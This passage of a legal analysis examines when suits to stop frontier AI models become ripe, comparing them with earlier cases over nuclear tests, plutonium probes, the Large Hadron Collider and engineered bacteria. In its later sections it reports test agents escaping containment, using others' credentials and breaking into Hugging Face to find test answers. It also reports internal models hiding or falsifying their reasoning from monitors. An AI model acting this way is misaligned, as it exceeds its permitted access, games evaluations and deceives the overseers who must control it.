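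The developer would reply that *Kingdomware* turned on the meaning of one statute, which was the same for every contract. A claim that a model is too dangerous depends on its abilities and safeguards, and both change from one model to the next. A jailbreak that works on one may fail on its successor. The Justice Department also conceded in its *Supplemental Reply Brief for the United States* that the dispute was "virtually certain" to recur. A developer would probably deny that it had settled plans for its next model, and could cite OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that it might not release that model at all.

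The plaintiff has a stronger argument if the complaint challenges a standing practice, such as releasing models that have failed the company's own safety tests. Such a complaint also fits California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the practice is unlawful regardless of what a particular model can do. If the complaint challenges only one model's abilities, the developer has the better argument, because it can say that the next model raises a new dispute. State courts apply their own mootness rules, and many allow a judge to decide an otherwise moot question if it is of broad public interest and likely to come up again.

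The exception also helps only plaintiffs who can still benefit from a ruling about the next occasion. Kingdomware lost some contracts but could bid for others. A bank that suffers fraud through one model would likewise benefit from a ruling before the next release, but people killed in a catastrophe would not.

### Why these rules do not help a premature suit

All of these rules preserve a case that was justiciable when the plaintiff filed it. In *Laidlaw*, Ginsburg explained that the chance of future misconduct may be too speculative to give a plaintiff standing but still substantial enough to keep a case from becoming moot. This is partly because the plaintiff must show at the start that the harm is likely, while a defendant that later stops the conduct must show that it will not resume.

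Her example was an earlier case in which the plaintiff, Adolph Lyons, sought an injunction against police chokeholds. He could not get one because he could not show a realistic threat that officers would choke him again. But the Court also said that a citywide suspension of chokeholds would not have made a valid claim moot, because the suspension was not permanent.

If a developer withdraws a hosted model after someone has properly sued over it, the developer must prove that the model will not return before a court will dismiss the case as moot. But a plaintiff who sues after the withdrawal and wants an injunction must show that the model will probably return.

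Someone who sues while a model is still in training probably lacks standing at the outset. Ginsburg wrote that the exception for short-lived disputes cannot help such a plaintiff, so it would not matter that every future model might come and go just as quickly. If the developer releases the model while the suit is pending, the plaintiff can ask to add that fact to the complaint or can file a new complaint, and the claim would then no longer be premature.

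## How have courts handled earlier attempts to stop a dangerous technology before it began?

Long before the 2026 suits over AI, plaintiffs sued to stop a nuclear test, two space probes carrying plutonium, a particle collider and a field test of engineered bacteria. Most relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). As Justice Breyer explained in *Ohio Forestry*, someone injured when an agency skips a study that NEPA requires can sue at once, so courts seldom told these plaintiffs that they had sued too early. Running out of time was a bigger problem. In the nuclear and space cases, judges ruled within days or hours of the planned event, when stopping it had become expensive and sometimes risky.

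### The Amchitka nuclear test

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran U.S. nuclear weapons tests, planned to explode a five-megaton warhead under Amchitka, an island off Alaska. Opponents feared that the test, code-named Cannikin, would cause an earthquake or tsunami or leak radiation into the sea. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Cannikin and the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971), eight environmental groups sued about four months before the explosion. The commission did not set a date for the test until late October.

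The plaintiffs spent most of those four months trying to get evidence. On August 30 the trial judge, George Hart, ruled for the government without giving reasons and halted discovery. The D.C. Circuit reversed on October 5. The government then argued that executive privilege protected its papers even from a judge's private inspection, and lost that argument on October 28. The plaintiffs got their first important documents on November 1, five days before the test.

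These papers supported some of their fears. The commission had told the public that radioactive water would most probably take a thousand years or more to reach the sea, but Russell Train, who chaired the government's own Council on Environmental Quality, thought heavily contaminated water might get there within ten years.

On November 3, 1971, in *Committee for Nuclear Responsibility v. Seaborg*, the D.C. Circuit found a "substantial question" about whether a planned nuclear test was legal but refused to stop it. The judges said they could not settle the case by rushing through several hundred pages of technical documents. They also considered the harm an injunction might cause. On October 26, the Atomic Energy Commission had begun filling the test hole with gravel, which made it impractical to recover the warhead. The government said that cancelling the test would waste at least $118 million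 and either delay a missile-defense system by a year or force the government to build an untested warhead. The judges admitted that they could not assess the national security claims, but gave them more weight than the money.

The government had made an injunction more costly while the case was pending. While a judge waits for better evidence, the defendant may take a step that cannot be undone.

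At 9:30 a.m. on Saturday, November 6, 1971, the U.S. Supreme Court heard argument in *Committee for Nuclear Responsibility v. Schlesinger* over whether to stop a nuclear test scheduled for 5 p.m. that day. Technicians had to arm the warhead by 12:30 p.m., and the Environmental Law Reporter believed that the justices were still debating at noon. The Court allowed the test by a vote of four to three, without giving reasons. Justice William O. Douglas would have stopped it because there was plainly no time to decide whether it was legal, and Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall would have stopped it to keep the case from becoming moot.

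The D.C. Circuit had already said that the explosion would not moot the question of whether the commission had broken the law, so the plaintiffs could still win a ruling after the bomb had gone off.

A second suit suggests that courts could have moved faster, though the plaintiffs lost again. The Aleut League sued in Alaska on September 2. After two days of hearings, Plummer (1971), in *Aleut League v. Atomic Energy Commission*, refused a preliminary injunction on October 8, five weeks after the suit was filed.

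### Two space probes carrying plutonium

NASA's Galileo probe, bound for Jupiter, used 48 pounds of plutonium dioxide for power. Three groups feared that if the space shuttle carrying the probe exploded, as *Challenger* had in 1986, the plutonium would spread over Florida. The Los Angeles Times' news-brief column *The Nation* (1989) reported their suit in late September, about two weeks before the planned October 12 launch.

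On October 10 Judge Oliver Gasch refused to issue a restraining order against the shuttle launch. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Faulty Control System Delays Shuttle Launch* (1989), he accepted that an accident might increase cancer rates, but he saw his job as deciding whether NASA's environmental study contained enough information for a reasoned decision. He found that it did, and added that the countdown had already begun.

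No judge had been willing to delay the launch, but a faulty engine controller then postponed it by five days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals Court Permits Shuttle Launching Today*, the appeals court turned the groups down the day before the new date. The shuttle lifted off on October 18.

One of the groups, the Florida Coalition for Peace and Justice, tried again in 1997 with the Hawaii County Green Party. NASA was about to send the Cassini probe to Saturn with 72.3 pounds of plutonium. The plaintiffs feared an accident at launch, or in August 1999, when Cassini would swing past Earth to gain speed. They sued on October 7, six days before the planned launch. In *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton*, Ezra (1997) held a hearing on October 10 and ruled against the plaintiffs the next day.

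The plaintiffs argued that they could not have sued sooner because President Clinton had approved the launch only on October 3. Judge David Ezra replied that NEPA does not apply to the President, and that the plaintiffs had had "ample opportunity" to sue because NASA had made its own final decision by about August 15. On this view, they had 59 days in which a suit would have been neither too early nor too late, while the Amchitka plaintiffs had run out of time after four months.

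Ezra also thought the plaintiffs had offered little beyond disagreement with NASA's conclusions, and that the harm they feared was speculative. NASA estimated the chance of a cancer death at 1 in 100,000 from a launch-pad accident and 1 in a million from an accidental re-entry. Delay would cost NASA $1 million a day, and a fueled rocket waiting on the pad might leak.

After wind and a software problem postponed the launch by two days, the plaintiffs returned with new evidence. A grand jury had just indicted people connected with a company that had supplied substandard parts for both the rocket and the probe. The government had known of the problem for at least two years but kept it secret during the criminal investigation, and outsiders learned of a possible safety problem only by chance, days before the launch. Ezra was satisfied that NASA had tested or replaced the parts, but wrote that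 without such proof "this would be a different case." Cassini launched on October 15.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Of all these plaintiffs, only the opponents of the Large Hadron Collider ultimately lost for lack of standing. Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued in Hawaii on March 21, 2008. They thought collisions between subatomic particles might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or start a reaction that would turn the planet into an exotic form of matter called a strangelet. They also feared that a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, might start a runaway reaction.

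The collider belongs to CERN, a European research organization, so the plaintiffs sued the American agencies that had helped pay for it. Judge Helen Gillmor, who later rejected the federal government's early suit against Hawaii, dismissed the case on September 26 (*Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, 2008). She found that the United States had paid $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. She ruled that this was too little money and control to count as the "major Federal action" that NEPA requires. She did not consider the American money budgeted for running the collider because that question was "not ripe".

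The collider was not running when the judge ruled, as Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* pointed out. CERN had first sent particles around the ring on September 10, but an electrical fault during testing then tore part of the machine from its anchors in the floor. The first collisions did not happen until November 2009.

When the appeals court ruled on August 24, 2010, the Large Hadron Collider had been producing collisions for nine months. It had reached half its full energy, according to Zyga (2010) in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that plaintiff Wagner lacked standing because a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. It added that an order against the American government would not affect CERN, which had not been properly served with the lawsuit.

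Opponents of CERN's Large Hadron Collider also failed in Europe. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) reports that a Swiss court dismissed a suit because a treaty gave CERN immunity. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt in a short e-mail that gave no reasons.

### How a judge might assess disputed science

Eric Johnson, a law professor, wrote his study because no court had considered whether the collider was dangerous. He wanted to know how a judge could have done so.

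Johnson found the usual tests of little help. Under one version of the preliminary-injunction test, a plaintiff needs only to raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favor. The loss of the Earth clearly outweighs a delay in physics research, so the ruling depends on whether the fear deserves to be taken seriously. A judge who cannot follow the equations has no way to check this. Johnson doubted that expert witnesses could solve the problem, since physicists might risk their careers by testifying against CERN, and CERN's critics believed their own lives were in danger.

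Cost-benefit analysis is no more reliable here. Judge Richard Posner estimated that an earlier collider on Long Island would produce a net loss of $100 million when he included a tiny chance of human extinction. Johnson replaced Posner's guesses about the value of the research and of a human life with others he considered equally plausible, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

He proposed that judges examine the people and institutions behind a safety claim, using four lines of inquiry:

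- whether the underlying theory is new or still changing
- whether the scientists may have made mistakes in their data or calculations
- whether group pressure may have discouraged doubts
- whether the people vouching for safety have a stake in the result

CERN did poorly on several of these. Physicists had repeatedly given confident assurances about colliders and later replaced the arguments behind them. Everyone who wrote the two main papers on black-hole safety had a connection to CERN. Johnson compared this to a drug company relying on its own employees to declare a drug safe. He still thought a catastrophe very unlikely, and left open whether a court should stop the collider.

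Johnson's approach suits frontier models because developers do much of their own safety testing, and a judge can recognize a conflict of interest without understanding how a model works. But a conflict of interest can show that an assurance of safety is unreliable without showing that the feared harm is likely. He also expected judges to find evidence of group pressure through discovery, and an early dismissal would prevent that discovery.

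### The engineered bacteria

The bacteria case went better for the plaintiffs. Scientists at the University of California had altered bacteria that help frost form on plants. They wanted to spray the new strain on a field of potatoes and other crops, hoping it would displace the natural bacteria and protect the plants from frost. The spraying would be the first deliberate release of genetically engineered organisms approved by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much medical research. Critics worried that the bacteria would spread beyond the field and harm the environment, perhaps even changing the climate.

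NIH approved the test on June 1, 1983. That September, three public-interest groups and two individuals sued under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The university planned to start the test around May 25, 1984. On May 18, a trial judge blocked it and barred NIH from approving any other release.

In *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), Judge J. Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit upheld the order against the university's test, finding that NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread. The minutes of its advisory committee had one sentence on the subject, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. The committee acknowledged there that insects or wind might carry some bacteria away but did not consider what those bacteria would do next. Wright did not have to decide whether the bacteria were dangerous, because NIH had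 failed to investigate a risk that it had identified in 1976.

The D.C. Circuit was willing to stop a particular test that it could examine, but it lifted the ban on future approvals. It found that ban too broad because the plaintiffs had not shown that NIH was likely to need a general study covering all such tests. The court warned that NIH would face another injunction if the agency treated a later experiment as carelessly.

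The university objected that NEPA binds only federal agencies. Wright answered that the university could not lawfully run the test without valid NIH approval, so a court could stop the university too. The same reasoning could apply to a private company that needed a federal agency's permission, but an AI developer usually needs no such permission to release a model.

The plaintiffs won a delay of about three years. Many of the same issues came up again in 1986 in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, after the Environmental Protection Agency gave a private company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, a permit to test altered bacteria outdoors. The permit complied with federal pesticide law, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1986). The company and the university both ran their field tests in April 1987.

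### Nuclear disputes that were ripe early

In two nuclear-power cases, the Supreme Court agreed to rule long before the feared event. The plaintiffs in both then lost on the merits.

*Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) concerned the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the total compensation for a nuclear accident to $560 million. People living near two nuclear plants that Duke was building in North and South Carolina sued in 1973, before either plant was running or any accident had happened. They argued that the limit was unconstitutional because it could leave victims without full compensation.

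Chief Justice Warren Burger based standing on the effects of the plants' normal operation, not on the risk of an accident. The plants would warm two nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation. The trial judge had also found that Duke would probably not finish them without the limit on liability, so striking down the limit would probably prevent those injuries.

Burger then held that the case was ripe. Scientists would learn a great deal from an accident, but it would not help a judge decide whether Congress could limit compensation. Waiting would leave the neighbors without a remedy for the injuries they could already expect, and leave the industry unsure of its liability. He upheld the limit. Justice Stevens agreed with that result but would not have decided whether the limit was valid, because he thought the chain of contingencies supporting the suit was too tenuous.

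The neighbors had cited minor harms that were almost certain alongside a catastrophe that might never happen. People living beside a data center might similarly cite its noise or water use. But they would also need to challenge a law that made the model possible, as the neighbors did with the limit on liability.

*Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Commission* (1983) concerned a 1976 California law that barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. Two power companies sued early, in 1978, arguing that the federal Atomic Energy Act overrode the ban.

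Justice Byron White ruled that the utilities' challenge to California's ban on new nuclear plants was ripe, although the plants did not exist. Whether federal law overrode the ban was mainly a legal question, and because a new plant took 12 to 14 years to plan and build, the utilities would have had to spend millions of dollars before learning whether California could refuse permission. White then upheld the ban because he accepted that California had adopted it for economic reasons and had not tried to regulate nuclear safety.

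The utilities also challenged a rule requiring each new plant to have enough space to store its used fuel. White held this claim unripe because the commission would decide case by case, and nobody knew whether it would ever find a plant's storage inadequate. Uncertainty about storage was also unlikely to change what the utilities did, since the ban remained in force and already blocked every new plant.

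*Pacific Gas and Electric* is more useful to companies that build a technology than to its opponents, because the hardship in that case, as in *Abbott Laboratories*, was the cost of planning around a government rule.

### What the successful suits had in common

| Case | What was feared | Suit filed | Activity began | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amchitka | Earthquake, tsunami, radiation leak | About July 1971 | November 6, 1971 | Injunction refused that day, without reasons |
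| Galileo | Plutonium release | Late September 1989 | October 18, 1989 | Refused October 10: NASA's study was adequate |
| Cassini | Plutonium release | October 7, 1997 | October 15, 1997 | Refused October 11: late suit, remote risk, costly delay |
| *Sancho* | Destruction of the Earth | March 21, 2008 | Collisions from November 2009 | Dismissed 2008: too little federal involvement; upheld 2010: no standing |
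| *Heckler* | Spread of engineered bacteria | September 1983 | April 1987 | Test blocked May 1984; upheld 1985 |
| *Duke Power* | Accident with limited compensation | 1973 | First plant in 1981 | 1978: ripe, but limit upheld |
| *Pacific Gas and Electric* | State ban on new plants | 1978 | No new plants | 1983: ban ripe but upheld; storage rule unripe |

The plaintiffs in *Heckler*, Amchitka and Cassini all had a specific planned activity, an approximate date and a government approval to challenge. Only the *Heckler* plaintiffs won, so these features are not enough. The *Heckler* plaintiffs also sued eight months before the test, and a single sentence made NIH's neglect obvious. Postponing a potato trial cost far less than unloading a rocket or abandoning a sealed warhead would have. With so few cases, it is hard to say which of these differences mattered most.

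Plaintiffs have occasionally won without a government decision to challenge. The village in *Wilsonville* used nuisance law to close a landfill, although the site was already open. Johnson describes a 1946 case, *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.*, that is closer to a suit over an unreleased model. A railroad in Kentucky asked the court to stop a mining company from removing the coal pillars that held up a mountainside above the railroad's tracks. The trial judge refused, partly because a landslide would kill people only if it happened at exactly the wrong moment.

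The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. It accepted that a disaster was unlikely, but wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". If judges applied that literally, they would have to stop nearly every dangerous activity, including running trains. But the case shows that a court can stop a private company to prevent an unlikely catastrophe. The railroad could identify the mountain, the mining method and the track below it, but few opponents of an unreleased model could describe the danger so exactly.

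### Disasters that did not happen

None of the feared catastrophes is known to have happened. The Environmental Law Reporter called the Amchitka explosion "uneventful", both probes left Earth safely, and the collider has run without destroying the planet. Defense lawyers can fairly cite this record against anyone who confidently predicts disaster. The injunctions would also have prevented useful work, such as Cassini's 13 years studying Saturn and its moons.

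But the record is weak evidence about small risks. Suppose the nuclear test, the two probes and the collider had each carried a 50% chance of disaster. All four would have ended safely only about 6% of the time, so predictions that gloomy were probably wrong. If each risk had been 5%, all four would have ended safely about 81% of the time. Four good results therefore cannot distinguish a 5% risk, which most people would find intolerable, from one in a million. A lawyer for Galileo's opponents cited government studies that put the chance of a shuttle accident at 1 in 78, which would still have made a safe launch almost 99% likely.

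The sample is also biased. If the collider had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be left to add the case to the list, so the list could only show that the Earth survived. Some technologies caused disasters that no lawsuit had tried to prevent. Johnson mentions *Challenger* and Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that was far more powerful than its designers expected and spread fallout over inhabited islands.

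The judges also deserve little credit for predicting the outcomes. Gasch declined to say whether Galileo was a good idea, Gillmor did not consider whether the collider was safe, and the justices in the Amchitka case did not explain their decision. Ezra came closest to assessing the danger, but he mostly accepted NASA's figures.

Some harms would also take a long time to appear. John Ellis, a CERN physicist, told colleagues that the best way to end the argument about the collider was to get it working. Johnson objected that this would prove nothing, because in some disaster scenarios a microscopic black hole would grow unnoticed inside the Earth for a long time. A similar objection applies to an AI developer that cites months of uneventful internal use, since a hidden flaw may appear only when many more people use the model or when someone tries to misuse it.

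## Which events before release could make a claim ripe?

The opponents of the Amchitka test and the engineered bacteria could name a place, an approximate date and a government decision. People who want to stop a frontier model usually have none of these. They need some other event before release that might make a claim ripe. To be useful, that event would have to remove some of the guesswork about harm, and outsiders would have to learn of it early enough to sue.

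### Training runs and computing thresholds

If a company announces a training run, a court knows the company intends to build a model, but not what the model will be able to do or whom it might hurt. Nearly every step between training and injury is uncertain.

A computing threshold gives the court a number to apply. SB 53, for example, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. But a model's size is a poor guide to its behavior. OpenAI describes the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. The company had trained the prototype to persist at tasks and to work in groups, which a count of operations would not have shown.

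Training can also affect outsiders directly. On May 13, 2026, during one of OpenAI's training runs, an agent (a model that acts on its own using software tools) searched Hugging Face with a stranger's credentials. On May 26, other agents used six more sets of credentials to create a repository there. The people whose credentials were used might have had small claims, but OpenAI did not make these events public until August 26. A suit at this stage would give a court months to act, but the court would usually have very little evidence.

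### Danger thresholds

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and the precautions the company will take if a model acquires them. In cybersecurity, OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

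In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was at this level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the finding on September 3, the day the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had also withheld details of its safety tests until it published the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model at launch. A plaintiff therefore had about a month at most to sue before release based on the tentative finding, and no time to do so after the firm one.

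Even the tentative finding was better evidence than the general warnings in Hunt's complaint, because it concerned a named model and came from the company that had tested it. A confirmed finding establishes the first two steps in the chain, that the company has trained the model and that the model has the dangerous ability. But it does not show that the safeguards will fail. OpenAI treated the finding as a reason to strengthen Astra's protections, not to withhold the model.

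A plaintiff might do better to treat the framework as a promise. If a company tells the public that it will release models above a certain threshold only with specified protections, and then prepares to release one without them, a state attorney general could call the promise deceptive without proving that the model would injure anyone.

This approach is weakened by the company's ability to rewrite its own promise. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records a change to the threshold that Anthropic's framework sets for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support, and it now describes one that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it may well be one, but a plaintiff who had relied on the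 old wording would first have to argue about which version applied.

Developers also word their findings cautiously. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that it treats the model as having abilities relevant to non-novel weapons, and that the model does not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. A company may "treat" a model as dangerous because it has not finished testing or wants a margin of safety. This is sensible, and a judge should not read it as an admission that the model is dangerous.

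### The Hugging Face incident

Harm during testing makes a much stronger case for ripeness, because the plaintiff does not have to predict that someone will get hurt. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Hugging Face found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the public models it hosted. It called in outside investigators and reported the break-in to law enforcement, but at the time it did not know whose model was responsible.

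OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own models were probably involved, and said so publicly the next day. It had been testing how well they could attack software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and searched for the test answers, some of which they found at Hugging Face.

According to a technical report OpenAI later published, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to part of its computing system, and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions in less than five days. By that account, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. They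 also read some operational records about search queries.

OpenAI acknowledged in late July that the models had also accessed four accounts on four other services in the same incident, and a few more during other tests. The agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems as well, although the company found no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI called the break-in "unprecedented", and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as a "warning shot" for the company and the world. OpenAI also conceded that in late May an internal team had noticed agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5 responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service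 and resumed testing on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several of them. Hugging Face acknowledged that the agents had exploited weaknesses in its systems, and it apologized to users for the disruption.

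### What the victim could claim

Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and pay for an investigation. Those are concrete injuries, so a claim for damages was ripe as soon as they occurred. It would not have mattered that the model that caused most of the damage was an internal prototype OpenAI never meant to release.

Whether the company would win is less certain. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, also lets some victims sue. Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Act and compared the break-in to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. But Robert Morris released his program on purpose, and the Act mostly punishes people who intend to get into a computer without permission. OpenAI says nobody directed its agents to do this.

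A negligence claim would fit the facts better because it depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The June 27 alarm would be an obvious exhibit. But many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and OpenAI would point to the weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face may also have little interest in suing. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believes OpenAI had "no malicious intent". The two companies investigated the break-in together, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to some of its most capable cybersecurity tools. So the company with the ripest claim had commercial reasons not to press it, and people who were more eager to stop OpenAI had not been injured by the incident.

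### Does a past incident justify an order against the next model?

Even a victim willing to sue might get only money, not an injunction. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), Adolph Lyons sought an injunction against police chokeholds after one had seriously injured him. Police officers had stopped him over a burned-out taillight at 2 a.m. on October 6, 1976. By his account, he offered no resistance, but an officer choked him until he lost consciousness and damaged his larynx.

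Justice Byron White, writing for a five-justice majority, accepted that Lyons could probably seek damages. To get an injunction, however, Lyons had to show a "real and immediate" threat that officers would stop him again and choke him without provocation. White wrote that Lyons would have to allege that Los Angeles officers always choked the people they met, or that the city had ordered or authorized them to do so. He noted that five months had passed between the stop and the lawsuit without another such encounter.

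Lyons's claim for damages did not help him get an injunction. White explained that even if that claim had given Lyons standing, he would still have lacked the likelihood of future injury that an injunction requires. Past wrongs are evidence of whether future injury is likely, but they are not enough by themselves.

Hugging Face would have a better argument than Lyons did. Lyons was one of millions of people who might meet a police officer in Los Angeles, while the agents targeted Hugging Face as a likely source of the answers they needed. They might do so again if OpenAI ran a similar test. Hugging Face could also point to the two earlier episodes in May. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the second to the July break-in, but the lack of a known connection could help Hugging Face, because unrelated agents going to the same place looks more like a pattern than an accident.

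OpenAI would answer that it has removed the threat. It disabled the test, cut back internet access from its research systems, and on July 25 stopped training and running the prototype. A plaintiff would certainly point out that OpenAI's staff still found one more version of a model from the same family on July 29. But most of OpenAI's changes came before Hugging Face could realistically have drafted a complaint. OpenAI had begun containing the problem by July 20, the day before the public learned that its models were responsible. Under *Laidlaw*, OpenAI would have had to prove that the danger was unlikely to return if the suit had come before the changes, but a plaintiff who sued afterwards would have to prove that it was likely to return.

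The link to the next model is weaker still. OpenAI says Astra took no part in exploiting Hugging Face. Another internal model in Astra's family regained unauthorized control of part of OpenAI's systems on July 19, using material that agents had left behind. A plaintiff could argue that the two models belong to the same family, and OpenAI would reply that it had given them different final training, which shapes much of a model's behavior.

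Test conditions also matter. The news site CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the models' tendency to compromise other systems can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's ordinary setup and instructions. If that is right, the same model may be more dangerous to outsiders during testing than after release. A break-in during testing is therefore good evidence for an order about testing, such as one requiring proper isolation and someone with authority to stop a test when an alarm sounds. It is much weaker evidence for an order against release.

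Courts have reasons not to apply *Lyons* too strictly here. Justice White was partly concerned about federal judges supervising local police, which isn't an issue when the defendant is a private company. Since 2014 the Supreme Court has also said that a "substantial risk" of injury can be enough. White also wrote that state courts need not follow the federal rules on standing and remedies. Florida is suing in its own courts, and Stan reports that its motion cites the Hugging Face breach.

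Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in dissent that, under the majority's rule, the city could continue its policy indefinitely as long as it was willing to pay for the resulting injuries and deaths, since nobody could prove that they would be the next person choked. An AI developer could similarly pay for each break-in and carry on testing. That may be tolerable when the developer has to pay only for new credentials and a few weeks of investigators' time, but it is not tolerable if the next incident could cause more damage than the developer could ever pay for.

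### Release dates

An announced release date shows a court when a model will leave the company but not what the model can do, so it is most useful when combined with a threshold finding. If a court knows that a company has trained a model, that the model has a dangerous ability and that release is certain, only two steps in the chain remain uncertain: the safeguards must fail and someone must get hurt.

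Waiting would hurt the people the model puts at risk, and their case is strongest if the developer plans to publish the weights, because copying begins as soon as they are out. An announcement of the release would be public, but a developer can announce a model and release it on the same day. It can also announce a date and miss it, which would let its lawyers describe even a scheduled release as a tentative plan.

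### Government decisions

A government purchase of an unreleased model gives plaintiffs a contract, a date and a public defendant. But the purchase does not give anyone outside the agency access to the model, and cancelling the contract would not stop the developer from releasing it. The purchase is more useful to plaintiffs whom the agency's own use of the model would affect. If the model is about to decide someone's disability benefits, for example, that person can describe an injury without alleging a catastrophe.

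Government approval would be a better trigger if developers needed it to release a model. The closest example in 2026 was the Commerce Department's June 30 decision to lift its restrictions on Claude Fable 5. The decision had a clear date and covered a specific model, but that model had already been public and was due back the next day. Opponents of its return would also have struggled to get a court to hear their case, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies.

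A refusal to act is usually harder to challenge than an action. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An agency's refusal of a formal request to write a new rule is easier to challenge, as *Massachusetts v. EPA* shows, but the process can be slow. In 1999 the petitioners asked the agency to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The agency refused in 2003, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007, when it only sent the question back to the agency. A developer could train and replace many models in those eight years.

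| Trigger | What is then certain | Who is hurt by waiting | Would outsiders know? | Time left before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run or computing threshold | A company is building a large model | Usually nobody identifiable | Only if the company announces it | Months |
| Danger-threshold finding | A named model has, or may have, a dangerous ability | Likely targets, such as hospitals | Sometimes only at release | For Astra, a month at most |
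| Harm in testing or internal use | An outsider has suffered an injury | The victim, if it is likely to happen again | The victim may, without knowing whose model it was | For Astra, 44 days after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Announced release date | The company intends to release the model | People the model puts at risk | Yes | Often none |
| Government purchase or approval | An agency has made a decision | People affected by that decision | Usually | For Fable 5's return, one day |
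| Government refusal to act | The agency will not step in for now | People a rule would have protected | Yes, if someone filed a public petition | Probably too little, since review can take years |

### Models that may never have a release

If a developer never releases a model, a plaintiff cannot wait for its release before suing. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and that some insiders want to stop training new ones altogether. One idea is to sell science, mathematics and business products that draw on such a model without making the model itself generally available. An internal model can still do a great deal. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem open for more than 150 years, and a prototype that only a few OpenAI employees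 used carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in.

If a developer plans to keep a model inside the company permanently, a judge cannot reasonably tell the plaintiff to wait for its release. Breyer dismissed the forest case because the Sierra Club would get another chance to sue before anyone cut down a tree. A plaintiff challenging an internal model may not get another chance until after someone has been hurt.

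The start of internal use is probably the best substitute for a release date. A model that employees already run every day resembles the landfill in *Wilsonville*, where the activity had begun but the damage had not yet occurred. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company's responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves". That statement makes it harder to argue that internal use is purely the company's own affair, although it is not an admission of a legal duty to outsiders.

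The village in *Wilsonville* also had trench records and an engineer who had poured dye into the ground. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have been difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that some hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Sworn testimony to this, with the test results, might persuade a judge that harm was likely. Without such evidence, the plaintiff has only a general worry, though an accurate one, about a model whose name, abilities and uses nobody outside the company knows.

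### Would lawsuits make developers disclose less?

Most of these triggers depend on what developers choose to publish. In its technical report, OpenAI is unusually frank about the alarm in June and the signs its staff had seen in May. If a plaintiff had used that account to stop Astra, the next developer's lawyers might have insisted on a much shorter one. Developers could also test less, or describe their danger thresholds so vaguely that no model would clearly cross them.

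Federal evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, partly so that people will not be afraid to make them. That protection might cover OpenAI's new security measures, but it might not cover the company's description of what went wrong.

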